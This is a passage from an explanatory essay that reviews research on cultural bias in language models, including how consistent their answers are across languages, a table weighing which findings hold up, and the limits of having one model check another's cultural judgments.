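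Khan and colleagues also report that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others, and that instructions to adopt a culture's perspective produced erratic answers unlike those of real people. In a separate case study, they revisited an earlier experiment in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The main findings did not hold up when they gave the models an option to express indifference.

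Newer models may be steadier. When Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77 per cent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 per cent. Repeating a question word for word is also an easier test of consistency than rewording it. So findings that recur across different surveys and formats deserve more trust than those that rest on a small difference in one format.

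| Finding | What supports it beyond one format | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Models' default views lean towards rich, liberal Western publics | Several surveys, many models and requests for advice | Yes, as a direction |
| Naming a culture steers a model better than using its language | Ten models and four versions of every question | Probably, on average; not for any one country |
| Simulated people vary less than real ones | Comparison with more than 700 people, but in four societies | Probably |
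| Claude is warmer in Hindi and Arabic than in English | Real conversations, with no list of answers to reorder | Yes, but the differences are small and Claude did the labelling |
| Claude resembles Germany more than the United States | Nothing; the margins of error overlap | No |
| Advice is 0.76 points too individualist | Nothing; the figure depends on the stretched scale | No, though the lean may be real |
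| In the user's own language, Claude gives more collectivist advice and Gemini more individualist advice | One machine translation of ten dilemmas | No |

Some published effects are small. Jeripity Venkata compared answers in the local language with answers in English when both named the country. The difference was about 0.14 points for each model, in opposite directions, which is less than 0.04 on the scale that Khan and colleagues used. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different formats and tasks, but a slightly clumsy translation could easily produce a difference of that size.

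### Which errors a question can repair

A model can correct a wrong guess about culture quite easily by asking the user. If it asks the woman in Chicago what she and her father want, it can help her without knowing where her family comes from, and it won't mistake a cultural average for her opinion.

A wrong picture of a culture is harder to correct by asking the user, because users often want to know about other people. The woman may know what she wants and still need to know how her aunts in Guadalajara will take it, or which kinds of help a Mexican family might accept from outsiders. If the model's information is wrong, asking her will not correct it. The developer needs better data from people who live in these communities and describe particular situations. The data should preserve their disagreements, including those between rich and poor, because a more accurate national average would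 still misdescribe many families. Until the developer has such data, the model should say that families differ and suggest that she talk to a relative who knows the aunts.

A model that treats its own ranking of values as neutral has no reason to ask a clarifying question. It treats "look after yourself first" as good advice and detects no problem in the woman's message. She may not notice the problem either, particularly if the answer is kind and mentions her culture.

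Checking one model with another doesn't solve this, because the second model may have the same bias. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that both models that scored his answers may have had it. Pourdavood had Claude classify its own advice, and a person who checked 40 of the answers agreed almost perfectly with Claude's classifications, but he notes that this person shared Claude's Western perspective. Their agreement therefore doesn't rule out a shared assumption.

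In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Assessment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about letting models do the sorting. They collected more than 5,000 questions with answers in 18 languages. Native speakers decided whether each question concerned a matter of global consensus or one on which societies legitimately differ. An acceptable answer had to uphold the consensus on the first kind of question and include several mainstream views on the second. Eight leading models, using the same criteria, agreed with the native speakers about 95 per cent of the time on easy cases but less than 66 per cent on hard ones. On the hard cases, where random guessing would score 50 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81 per cent in English and 51 per cent in Japanese and Korean.

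The hard cases were mostly ones on which three models had already disagreed, which partly explains the low scores. The human labels are also disputable. Chen and colleagues count "safeguarding sovereignty" as a consensus value, but India and Pakistan can both endorse it and still disagree about Kashmir. They expect answers on LGBTQ+ issues to reflect the range of laws and opinions, but a developer whose minimum standards protect same-sex couples would limit that range.

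A developer should therefore sort difficult subjects in advance, with help from people who speak the language and disagree with one another. It should also show them finished answers without saying what to look for. Readers in Guadalajara, Lagos and Seoul could each mark the assumptions in the advice about the woman's father. If several mark the sentence about protecting her career, the developer has found an assumption that the model could not have reported, and can train the model to ask about it.
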